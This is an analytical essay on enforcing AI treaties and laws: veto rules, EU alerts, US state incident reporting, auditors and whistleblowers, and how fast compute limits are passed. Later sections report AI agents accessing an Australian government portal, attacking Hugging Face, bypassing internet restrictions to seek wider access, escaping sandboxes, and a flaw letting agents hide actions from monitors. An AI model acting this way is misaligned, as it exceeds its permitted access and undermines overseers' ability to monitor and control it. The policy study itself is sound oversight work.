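The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to exclude the accused party from the vote. On a two-member council, the accuser would then decide alone. That would be unacceptable for finding a violation, but it may be tolerable for ordering an inspection.

The November agreement already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. If the United States and China could each order up to that many inspections of the other without consent, the cap would limit harassment. New START had a similar quota, but only for declared sites. An AI inspector might ask to enter a military building that officially has no AI chips, so the two governments would insist on strict rules about what inspectors could see. They might still refuse such inspections, but it would be useful to learn that before signing.

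Findings need to come from a third party, and the arbitration rules in the IAEA's model safeguards agreement offer a precedent. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If a side fails to name anyone within 30 days, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint someone, so a state can't block the case by refusing to take part. An AI agreement would have to shorten the 30 days considerably. It could also leave penalties to the council, since many governments would let a panel rule on facts but not impose sanctions.

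The other obvious remedy is to expand the council, which the November text allows. Expansion alone would not help, because every new member would also get a veto. The consensus rule would have to change at the same time, and under Article XIV only the existing members can change it, again by consensus.

### Institutes and trade penalties

Some proposals don't include a council of governments. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a "conditional" treaty, under which developers could train models above a certain size only if they passed audits. The auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and risk management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

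This would save time, because the people who assess a case could also act on it. But "unacceptable" is as open to dispute as "unsafe". The institutes are also government bodies, and their independence would matter more than that of inspectors who can only report. Scholefield and colleagues cite research suggesting that, because of access and security clearance, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. Other institutes would then have to accept its results. The American institute would judge American companies and a Chinese body would judge Chinese ones, which is a milder version of the self-veto. Much would depend on whether a foreign institute could order a pause when the home institute objected.

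Scholefield and colleagues also describe a scheme that Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023. An international organisation would set standards and certify states that met them, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A state that stopped enforcing the standards could lose its certificate and, as a result, some of its export markets. This penalty would not require referral to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto it.

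The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, already works somewhat like this. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks elsewhere more wary of doing business with them. But it decides by consensus. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not blacklist Russia over the next two years, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. A trade penalty can avoid a veto in the UN Security Council, but some body still has to decide when to apply it. Governments that applied the penalty would also harm themselves, since a country that depended on American AI services would suffer if the United States lost its certificate.

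*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) argues that AI governance needs a mechanism to stop powerful states from shielding themselves with a veto. Its counterpart to referral is a proposal that funding agencies make grants conditional on compliance. This could work on a university laboratory but is unlikely to work on a government with its own data centres.

### Proposals without a voting rule

Several proposals do not specify how the body would vote. Wasil and colleagues recommend that an AI body balance the leading AI powers against the rest of the world, much as the IAEA's Board does with nuclear powers. They leave for future work which decisions the body should make and how. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the November agreement but takes no position on how the verification body should be designed, treating that as mainly a political question.

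That division of labour is reasonable for a technical paper, but the council's design also affects the technical work. If the accused can block a visit, engineers have to develop methods that work from outside the building, which are usually less reliable and may cost more. If inspectors have a right of entry, cheaper methods may be enough.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find no structured way to tell whether the proposed agreements are enforceable. Their criticism also applies to the conditional treaty, which Barten co-wrote a year earlier. They suggest starting from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under its control. An agreement would then have to stop anyone from acquiring such capacity outside its control, find any that already exists there, and prevent controlled capacity from escaping. Of these tasks, the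 veto in the November agreement most hinders finding existing uncontrolled capacity.

They also propose looking for each policy's "enforcement breaking point", the training size at which it stops working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. If research continued at that pace, a secret project that needed 1,000 H100s today would need about 37 in three years. The November agreement restricts research to prevent this, but if the restrictions didn't fully work, the number of places worth inspecting would grow very quickly. Twenty inspections a year in each country would then cover too few of them, even if the council approved every one.

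## How laws and company promises send cases to regulators

The treaties are still drafts, but regulators in the European Union and some American states can already act against AI developers without asking a council of governments. The weakness is in detection, because a regulator often learns of a problem only if the company decides to report it.

### The European Union's qualified alert

Article 90 of the EU's AI Act lets outside experts start a case. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can send the office a "qualified alert". The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules for systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is that powerful, so the panel can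 also report a developer that has not disclosed such a model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all the panel's members to vote for an alert. The Commission has recruited 60 experts, so an alert needs 31 votes. If 15 experts did not reply, 31 of the other 45, or 69 per cent, would have to vote in favour. The panel's own rules may make alerts easier to pass, because the regulation allows voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used that procedure for alerts, it would have something close to a red-light rule.

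The voters are experts who serve in their own name and may not work for an AI developer. No government has a vote, which removes most of the bargaining seen at the IAEA. But the panel has no inspectors and no right to enter a data centre. To get documents from a developer, a rapporteur (the member in charge of a task) needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 experts, and must then persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read them. The other 57 experts would have to vote based on what those three told them, so their votes would be much less independent than one would expect from a panel of 60.

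Panel members can start work on an alert without a request from the AI Office, but they aren't paid for it, because the Commission pays experts only for tasks the office has requested. Any three members can also ask the panel's chair to arrange a hearing with outside witnesses. The Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions, so a hearing is a poor way to investigate a developer that might destroy evidence.

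The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the alert is not complete until the panel supplies it. If the office decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the office to give reasons for refusing a request for documents but not for closing an alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces the Act's preamble, according to which alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The binding text of Article 90 is weaker, providing only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

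The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* notes that panel members may carry out the evaluation. The Commission can also ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not expressly let the Commission halt a training run, and even a prompt two-week review would take up a third of a six-week run.

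No alert has become public since 2 August 2026, the procedure's start date according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. This is weak evidence that none has been issued, because the AI Office has no clear duty to publish alerts.

The Commission can also learn of problems from developers and whistleblowers. Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 sets deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, including those who go straight to an authority.

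### Incident reports in three American states

California's law on frontier models has been in force since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
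|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Annual outside audit | None | None | From January 2028 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
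| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In those cases, the report goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police.

The developer decides whether an incident meets the legal definition, and the definition is narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

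1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. Catastrophic means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

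The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same four clauses. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's parameters and nobody was hurt, neither state would require a report. Only the clause on deception covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. It might apply to an agent that bypasses its developer's network filter, as one did before OpenAI stopped a training run in September, but the developer would first have to conclude that its own model had become materially more dangerous.

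California and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a promise in the framework violates state law. None of the three laws forbids a training run, but if a company's framework commits it to pause training when a model reaches a certain level of hacking skill, and the company keeps training, the attorney general can sue. The company can avoid this by changing the framework first. It has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days but doesn't need anyone's approval.

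The fines are also too small to deter a large company. A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. A public lawsuit would probably worry an American developer more than the penalty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York acts expressly bar private lawsuits, so in those states the attorney general would have to bring it.

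### Employees who report

An employee can go to the authorities without waiting for a vote or an audit. California's law forbids a frontier developer to punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" this. Illinois applies the same test and also protects reports to its emergency management agency. Large developers in both states must run an anonymous internal channel, and in Illinois they must send the person who used it monthly updates on what the company has done.

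Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices something alarming while working on data centres is not covered. California's older employment law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, and Illinois also keeps its general whistleblower act. The new laws mainly add protection for reporting dangers that break no rule, and only for safety staff.

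Employees of an outside auditor have less protection from retaliation than a developer's own employees, because a developer that cancels the auditor's contract has not retaliated against one of its employees. MIRI's draft treaty promises asylum to informants whether or not they work for the developer.

### What an auditor has to do on finding a breach

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that California's and New York's acts do not. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must describe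 any material deviation from the rules.

But the auditor gives this report to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a summary and send the state a redacted copy. Officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version. The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with the law, and must explain the redactions in general terms. The act also exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit.

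The auditor has no duty to tell the state anything, even if it finds a serious breach. The developer may also require confidentiality, and the act makes no exception for a warning to the attorney general. A developer could violate its framework the day after an audit ended, and the state might not receive a report on the violation for 13 months.

The audit's required scope is also narrow. It must cover the act's section on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report incidents is in another section. A developer that hid an incident could therefore receive a clean audit, unless the auditor treated the concealment as a breach of the framework's rules on responding to incidents.

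California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, and neither closes this gap. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register from January 2029. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence and keep their evidence for ten years. They too report to the company they have audited. The law provides for referring auditors who break its rules to the attorney general, but it does not provide for referring developers. An earlier version would have banned auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The enacted text drops that ban, so whether auditors may disclose such information depends largely on their contracts, although accountants who do this work must still follow their profession's rules on client confidentiality.

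The second law, SB 813, creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as the country's first framework for independent assessments of AI risk, but under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations. Their annual reports to the state cover their methods, governance and funding. Developers still have some reason to hire one, because a court may consider the audit as evidence in a lawsuit over harm the model caused. The state can suspend an organisation that misrepresents facts in an audit report, which might discourage auditors from clearing a developer they know to be in breach.

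The White House accord will bring in auditors sooner, by the end of 2026, and state law may make this voluntary promise partly enforceable. California bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company falsely announced that it had met the accord's terms, the attorney general could probably sue over the announcement. A company that wrote the accord's terms into its published framework would have to comply with them. Neither rule would apply to a company that ignored the accord and said nothing about it.

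### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Biometric Update describes Amodei's proposal as "employee-like access". Such evaluators could learn of a problem far sooner than an annual auditor because they could see a training run in progress.

Neither company seems to have published signed terms, so it is unclear whom the evaluators may tell about their findings. Earlier practice suggests that the companies will want some control over what evaluators say. When METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve its report. A developer with that right can delay or block unfavorable findings.

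Visiting evaluators with the same access as employees do not have the same legal protection. The California and Illinois acts invalidate contracts that stop covered employees from going to the authorities, but they have no such rule for visiting evaluators. A 2016 federal law helps somewhat by protecting individuals from trade-secret liability if they confidentially report a suspected violation of the law to a federal, state or local official. This would cover reporting a suspected breach of a developer's published framework, which California law requires the developer to follow, but not a breach of the White House accord alone.

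The federal protection also leaves the company free to end the arrangement. An evaluator who reported a suspected breach to California's attorney general might win in court and still lose access, along with any chance of working at another developer. A contract could address this by naming the authorities the evaluator may contact without the company's consent and guaranteeing access for some months after a report. Until the companies publish terms like these, the evaluators are better seen as a way to detect problems than as a way to refer them to authorities.

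### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent under test got into non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Biometric Update reports that an Australian review later found the agent had not reached any sensitive personal data.

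OpenAI found out in August, which began 44 days after the access, so at least 44 of those 84 days passed before it knew. More than half the delay therefore came from OpenAI's failure to detect the access, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that part. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia, depending on when in August it found out.

California's law was the only one of the three state acts in force, and it probably did not require a report. The agent had entered a government's files, which is different from someone stealing the model's parameters. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. If OpenAI had considered the incident reportable, it would have had 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services.

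The report might then have gone no further than California. The Illinois act lists the bodies to which the state may pass an incident report, all of them American: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. California's list is much the same. Neither law requires a developer to notify the owner of a system if the developer's model breaks into it, so an owner in another country would depend on one government choosing to warn another.

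The EU's procedure fits the case only slightly better. The portal was outside Europe and the agent was still being tested, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident in the EU. The scientific panel could have issued an alert if it suspected that the same model posed a risk in the EU, but it had no way of learning about the incident before the Australian prime minister made it public on 23 September.

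An evaluator working inside OpenAI could have helped, especially by reading the agent's logs in June. But telling the Australian government would have been legally risky, because the US federal protection for disclosing trade secrets covers reports to American officials and does not mention foreign ones.

Developers should have to report unauthorised access to another organisation's systems promptly, before anyone knows how much harm it did. The narrow definitions could be defended on the grounds that this incident turned out to be minor, and that a regulator who received every such report would have little time for the serious ones. But the Australian government had to carry out its own review to establish that the agent had not reached sensitive data, and it could not begin that review until somebody told it about the incident.

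### Should auditors report directly?

Since 1995, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has required American financial auditors to report likely illegal acts. An auditor who finds one first tells the company's management and its audit committee. If the act is material and management does not deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and show the auditor that it has done so. If it does not, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC within another business day. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over that report's contents.

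A similar duty for AI auditors would mainly save time. Under the Illinois act, a finding reaches the state up to 30 days after the developer receives the audit report, while Section 10A allows two business days once the board has the auditor's report. The state would also get the finding before the developer had redacted it. The duty would make the auditor's position easier too, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an auditor who volunteered information about one might never work for the others. If every auditor had to report, a developer could not avoid the risk of being reported by hiring a more discreet one.

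The usual objection is that people talk less freely to someone who may report them. This has some force for embedded evaluators, because the companies invited them in and can ask them to leave. Anthropic or OpenAI might offer less access, or none, to an evaluator who has a duty to notify the attorney general. The objection has less force for the Illinois auditors, because the law requires developers to hire them and open their files to them. Staff can still be unhelpful, but the auditor can record that in the report.

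Auditors might also report every small irregularity to protect themselves, but the industry is small enough for a regulator to handle the reports. If ten developers each prompted 20 reports a year, and each report took an analyst a week to assess, the 200 reports would occupy about five analysts. A rule limited to material breaches, like the one for financial auditors, would require fewer analysts.

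A better reason for caution is that an auditor's report might describe how to defeat a model's safeguards, and a state emergency office may not be able to protect the report from a capable foreign spy. Federico Fusco, a legal scholar whose proposals Biometric Update summarises, would have evaluators keep such findings confidential. An auditor could do this and still tell the regulator which rule the developer broke and when, leaving the technical details at the company for officials to inspect.

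Experience with Section 10A suggests that a duty to report may achieve little on its own. The SEC received only about 30 reports under it between 1996 and 2003, according to the Government Accountability Office, even though those years included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The small number might mean that companies usually corrected problems once an auditor threatened to report them, or that auditors avoided conclusions that would force them to report a client.

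Even so, the staged procedure would work better for the Illinois auditors than the present rule. An auditor who found a material breach could give the developer 72 hours to report it, the time Illinois already allows for incidents, and then tell the attorney general directly if the developer had not. The developer would have time to correct a mistaken finding but could not keep a valid one from the attorney general. The legislature would have to override any confidentiality clause that prevented such disclosure and extend the audit to cover incident reporting. To help in a case like Australia's, it would also have to let the attorney general warn a foreign government.

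## A suspected unsafe training run, step by step

Seventy-two hours is a short deadline for an auditor, but a training run can pass a compute limit in that time. MIRI's November 2025 agreement sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass it in about 70 hours, and 100,000 would pass it in about seven. To prevent that, someone would have to notice the run, work out what was wrong with it and get it stopped before then.

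### What could raise suspicion

Electricity use is the most obvious sign of a large site. With their servers and cooling, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts. A site that size needs a substation and power lines that satellites can photograph, and its waste heat shows up in thermal images. But 1,000 H100s draw only about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as a hospital. Scher and colleagues rate electricity monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers at sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but they don't count on it at 1,000. Heavy industry could also hide a larger cluster, so they suggest inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has secretly become a data centre.

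Sales records can help find much smaller clusters, because only a few companies make nearly all AI chips. If a distributor sold 2,000 chips to a company that declared 1,000, inspectors would know to ask about the rest. But the records don't show where the chips are now or what they are computing, and they don't include smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for at least ten undeclared sites with 10,000 chips each.

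At a declared site, inspectors can also monitor how the operator uses the chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange the adjustments they calculate, so with current algorithms training needs far more traffic between chips than answering queries does. Heavy traffic is better evidence of training than a power reading. Traffic is a less reliable sign of reinforcement learning, because producing trial answers looks much like answering customers' queries.

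Inspectors could also require the operator to log every job, and could then rerun a random sample to check the results. If 5 per cent of the logged jobs were false entries that hid a training run, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Rerunning jobs can't reveal work that the operator left out of the log, so inspectors would also have to compare the log with the power the chips used. Chips that securely reported their own use would make this easier, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop ones that could withstand tampering by a capable state.

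An employee may be the only source who knows what a run is for. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers for sites of every size the agreement covers. But nobody can count on an employee coming forward within 70 hours, and investigators need time to check the claim. Intelligence agencies may learn of a run sooner, for instance from an intercepted message, but may not want to show other governments how they found out.

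| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show | Smallest site where Scher and colleagues rate it very useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | A site is running more equipment than it declared | What the equipment is computing | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Satellite images | An undeclared building with heavy power lines and cooling | What is inside the building | 10,000 |
| Sales records | A buyer has not declared all its chips | Where the missing chips are | 16 |
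| Monitoring of chip use | Declared chips are probably training a model | Anything about undeclared chips | Not rated by size |
| Whistleblowers | Who ordered a run and why | Whether the informant is mistaken or lying | 16 |

### Hidden, oversized and dangerous runs

A hidden run is one that nobody declared. Under the November agreement, a state must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, so failing to report one is a violation even if it stays well below 10²⁴. Inspectors therefore don't need to measure a hidden run precisely, but they have to rely mostly on outside evidence. If the whole site is undeclared, they may not know whom to order to stop.

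An oversized run is a declared run that exceeds its approved size or the treaty's limit. This is the easiest violation to catch, because inspectors are already in the building and know the planned total. A run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 10,000 H100s should take about 35 hours. If the chips were still training after 40 hours, the inspectors would have reason to ask why, and the run would not reach the treaty's limit for another 30 hours.

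A dangerous run stays within its limits but produces a model that behaves alarmingly, for instance by breaking into other computers. The technical body can ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and test them. The body may have plenty of evidence, but experts can disagree about what it means, and the operator may not have broken any rule.

The right response depends on which of these the staff suspect. A power reading might justify a search for a hidden run, but it does not show whether a model is dangerous. An alarming test result might justify stopping a declared run at once.

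### A 70-hour run against the treaty's deadlines

Suppose a member state has declared that a site with 10,000 H100s is used only to answer customers' queries, and the operator secretly begins a training run there. After 24 hours the staff see that power use did not fall overnight. They share the reading, and another government immediately raises a formal concern. The suspected state uses all the time the agreement allows, and the council takes two days to approve a challenge inspection.

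| Event | Hours since the run began | Computation on 10,000 H100s, as a multiple of the limit | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government raises a concern | 24 | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| Deadline to acknowledge it (36 hours) | 60 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Deadline to explain (5 days) | 144 | 2.1 | 21 |
| The council approves an inspection | 192 | 2.7 | 27 |
| Deadline to admit inspectors (24 hours) | 216 | 3.1 | 31 |

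The run on 10,000 chips passes the limit ten hours after the state has to acknowledge the concern and about three days before it has to explain itself. With 100,000 chips, the run passes the limit 17 hours before anyone complains. Two days is also an optimistic assumption for the council, which has no deadline. The run could also be faster. Scher and colleagues' own estimates assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent of peak speed, so the run would reach the limit in 28 hours on 10,000 chips and in less than three on 100,000.

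A government that suspected the run could save time by requesting a challenge inspection immediately, since nothing in the agreement seems to require it to wait for an explanation. If the council approved the request at once, inspectors would get in by hour 48, when the run on 10,000 chips would be 68 per cent of the way to the limit. But approval would require the consent of both the United States and China, and one of them might be the suspect.

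The deadlines in older treaties would also be too long. The chemical treaty's red-light rule would prevent the council from delaying the inspection, but the suspected state could keep inspectors outside the site for five days after receiving notice, until hour 144. If the accuser asked for clarification first, the suspected state could take ten days to reply. Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors might not reach the country until hour 168, when the run would have used 2.4 times the limit.

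A council like the IAEA's Board could meet on 72 hours' notice. That would be at hour 96, a day after the run passed the limit. The Board took 51 days to refer North Korea in 1993, and in that time 10,000 chips could do more than 17 times the computation that MIRI's limit allows.

Passing the limit would not necessarily be a disaster, though. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, and estimate that DeepSeek-V3, an existing Chinese model, took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It would take 10,000 H100s almost nine days to match that, and even 100,000 of them would need 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. A council that acted within two weeks might therefore be too late to enforce the limit but still in time to prevent the training of a much more powerful model.

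A site with many more chips is much easier to find, but its run also reaches the limit sooner. The hidden site in the earlier example, with 1,000 H100s, needed 29 days to reach the limit, so the agreement's procedure could stop the run if anyone suspected it within the first two weeks. A site with 100,000 chips would reach the limit in seven hours, and only its operator or an inspector already on site could act in that time.

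### Pausing a run before anyone votes

Under MIRI's agreement, the technical body can pause a worrisome run until its staff consider it safe to continue. The notes by Scher and colleagues suggest that these pauses take effect immediately, before either council member can use its veto. If the run is in the United States or China, the host government could then cancel the pause within minutes.

The Director-General could also stop a particular run by using the emergency power over training limits. If an approved run had used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the Director-General could lower the limit for everyone to 2 × 10²³, and the host state would have to halt the run. But other states would also have to halt any runs above the new limit, including runs that nobody suspected.

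The agreement mentions the council's approval and veto only for emergency changes that last beyond 30 days. On the most natural reading, the Director-General could halt many of the world's medium-sized runs for a month without facing a veto, but could not keep a single suspicious run paused even briefly if the United States or China objected. The drafters probably did not intend this. A lawyer could argue that the council's general veto over the technical body applies from the first day, but then neither the emergency power nor the pause power would bind the two countries most likely to host a dangerous run.

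A third power would suit the hidden run in the example better. If the staff cannot get enough assurance that chips at a declared site are not doing prohibited work, those chips "must be powered off". The staff don't have to prove a violation or test a model. But some of the 10,000 chips were answering customers' queries, and shutting them all down would cut off those customers too.

Slowing the connections between the chips would be less drastic. The agreement allows the technical body to restrict these connections in order to distinguish training from ordinary use. Training needs much more traffic between chips, so slower connections could stall a large run while customers' queries continued, at least if each query needed only a few closely connected chips.

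The staff can order any of these measures but depend on the operator to obey. Scher and colleagues also propose chips that the council could switch off remotely, though the United States and China would both have to agree first. Scher and colleagues also mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. The chips would then stop by default, but a diplomatic quarrel could shut down services that hospitals and banks rely on.

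A better pause order would combine the speed of the existing one with the time limit of the emergency rule. The technical body could pause a single run for up to 14 days, and no government could veto the pause during that time. The host state could argue its case while inspectors gathered evidence. American federal courts treat temporary restraining orders similarly. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days, and the party asking for it usually has to provide money to cover the other side's losses if the order proves wrong.

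A council of two governments has no good default for what happens to the pause after 14 days. If the pause ended unless both governments extended it, the host could wait for it to expire. If it continued unless both lifted it, the host's rival could prolong it indefinitely. Independent arbitrators would have to decide, as they would for findings. A council of 15 that voted by majority could use either default.

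### What a wrongful pause costs

An operator can pause a training run without losing the work already done by saving a checkpoint and resuming from it later. The most direct cost is idle chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. Spread over four years, that price comes to about $2.1 million a day for 100,000 idle chips, or about $210,000 a day for 10,000. A two-week pause would cost roughly $30 million with 100,000 chips, not counting the building or staff.

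Whether a pause is worth that cost depends on how likely a violation is and how much harm it would do. Suppose a pause would prevent $1 billion in damage, California's threshold for a catastrophe, if the suspicion was right. A one-day pause on 100,000 chips would then be worthwhile if the chance of a violation was at least about one in 500, and a two-week pause if it was at least about 3 per cent. These figures count only the cost of the chips, but they show that a short pause can be reasonable on evidence far too weak to support a finding of a violation.

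The staff should need more evidence to extend a pause than to start one, because false alarms could be frequent. In the earlier example of 500 data centres, the automatic check raised a false alarm at 2 per cent of innocent sites. If the staff ran that check every week and paused every site that failed, an innocent site could expect about one pause a year. Operators might tolerate losing a day each time. But if each pause lasted two weeks, about 20 innocent sites would be idle at any moment, and operators would have good reason to oppose the system.

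Lost time can also hurt a developer much more than idle chips do, since a rival may release a better model first. The technical body could compensate operators for their idle chips, but hardly for losing their lead. An American company whose run stopped while a Chinese company's continued might suspect the staff of bias. The agreement allows the technical body to pause a "class of training runs", so it could pause comparable runs in both countries. This would be fairer to rivals, but a mistaken pause would do more damage.

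An operator could reduce its losses by using the paused chips to answer customers' queries. But the staff would then find it harder to confirm that training had stopped, because the site would still draw power. If the chips stood idle, a sharp fall in power use would be good evidence that the operator had obeyed.

The harm from a late pause is harder to reverse, because the developer may already have copied a dangerous model elsewhere. The case for pausing first is therefore strongest when a run is nearly finished or the model might do damage during training. It is weaker when a run has barely started, because staff would have time to ask questions.

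### OpenAI's run of 20 September 2026

No treaty body has paused a training run, but companies have stopped their own. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. It sent an outside chatbot 18 questions to help with its task, including some about how to get wider access. The problem was the model's behaviour during a permitted run.

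Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automated monitor first detected the breach and flagged it within 15 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes confusion over whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

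OpenAI already had a rule for this situation. A month earlier, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) had described new procedures under which staff had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was false. If they couldn't, they had to pause the run immediately. OpenAI describes the rule slightly less strictly, saying teams are "expected to pause" unless they can conclusively rule out a real problem.

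The rule puts the burden on those who want to continue, and it doesn't require anyone to prove a violation or hold a vote. Even so, the run continued for about five times as long as the rule allowed. In two and a half hours, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could do more than a third of the computation MIRI's agreement permits. A pause power therefore needs a tested switch and a named person who must use it.

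OpenAI had been slower to notice a problem in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In September the monitor worked quickly, and most of the delay came after the alert.

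An outside inspector who had received the September alert at the same time as OpenAI's staff could have applied the 30-minute rule independently. The inspector would have needed access to the company's monitoring system, and so would also have received many false alarms and some commercial secrets. But an inspector who received only a report afterwards could not have shortened the delay.

OpenAI made every decision in the case. It stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The company published an account within a week. Press reports do not mention any regulator or other outside authority that it had to consult or notify.

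OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That figure comes from a wider review that began after the July attack, so it does not show who learned about the September run. Sam Altman said OpenAI would be as transparent as it could, but that other companies would decide whether to disclose flaws OpenAI's agents had found in their systems.

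During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed these flaws before it resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI said it would not resume the run that had caused the original incident.

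OpenAI itself also decided when it was safe to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. Verifying fixes to the monitoring matters because OpenAI learned of the breach in September from its monitor.

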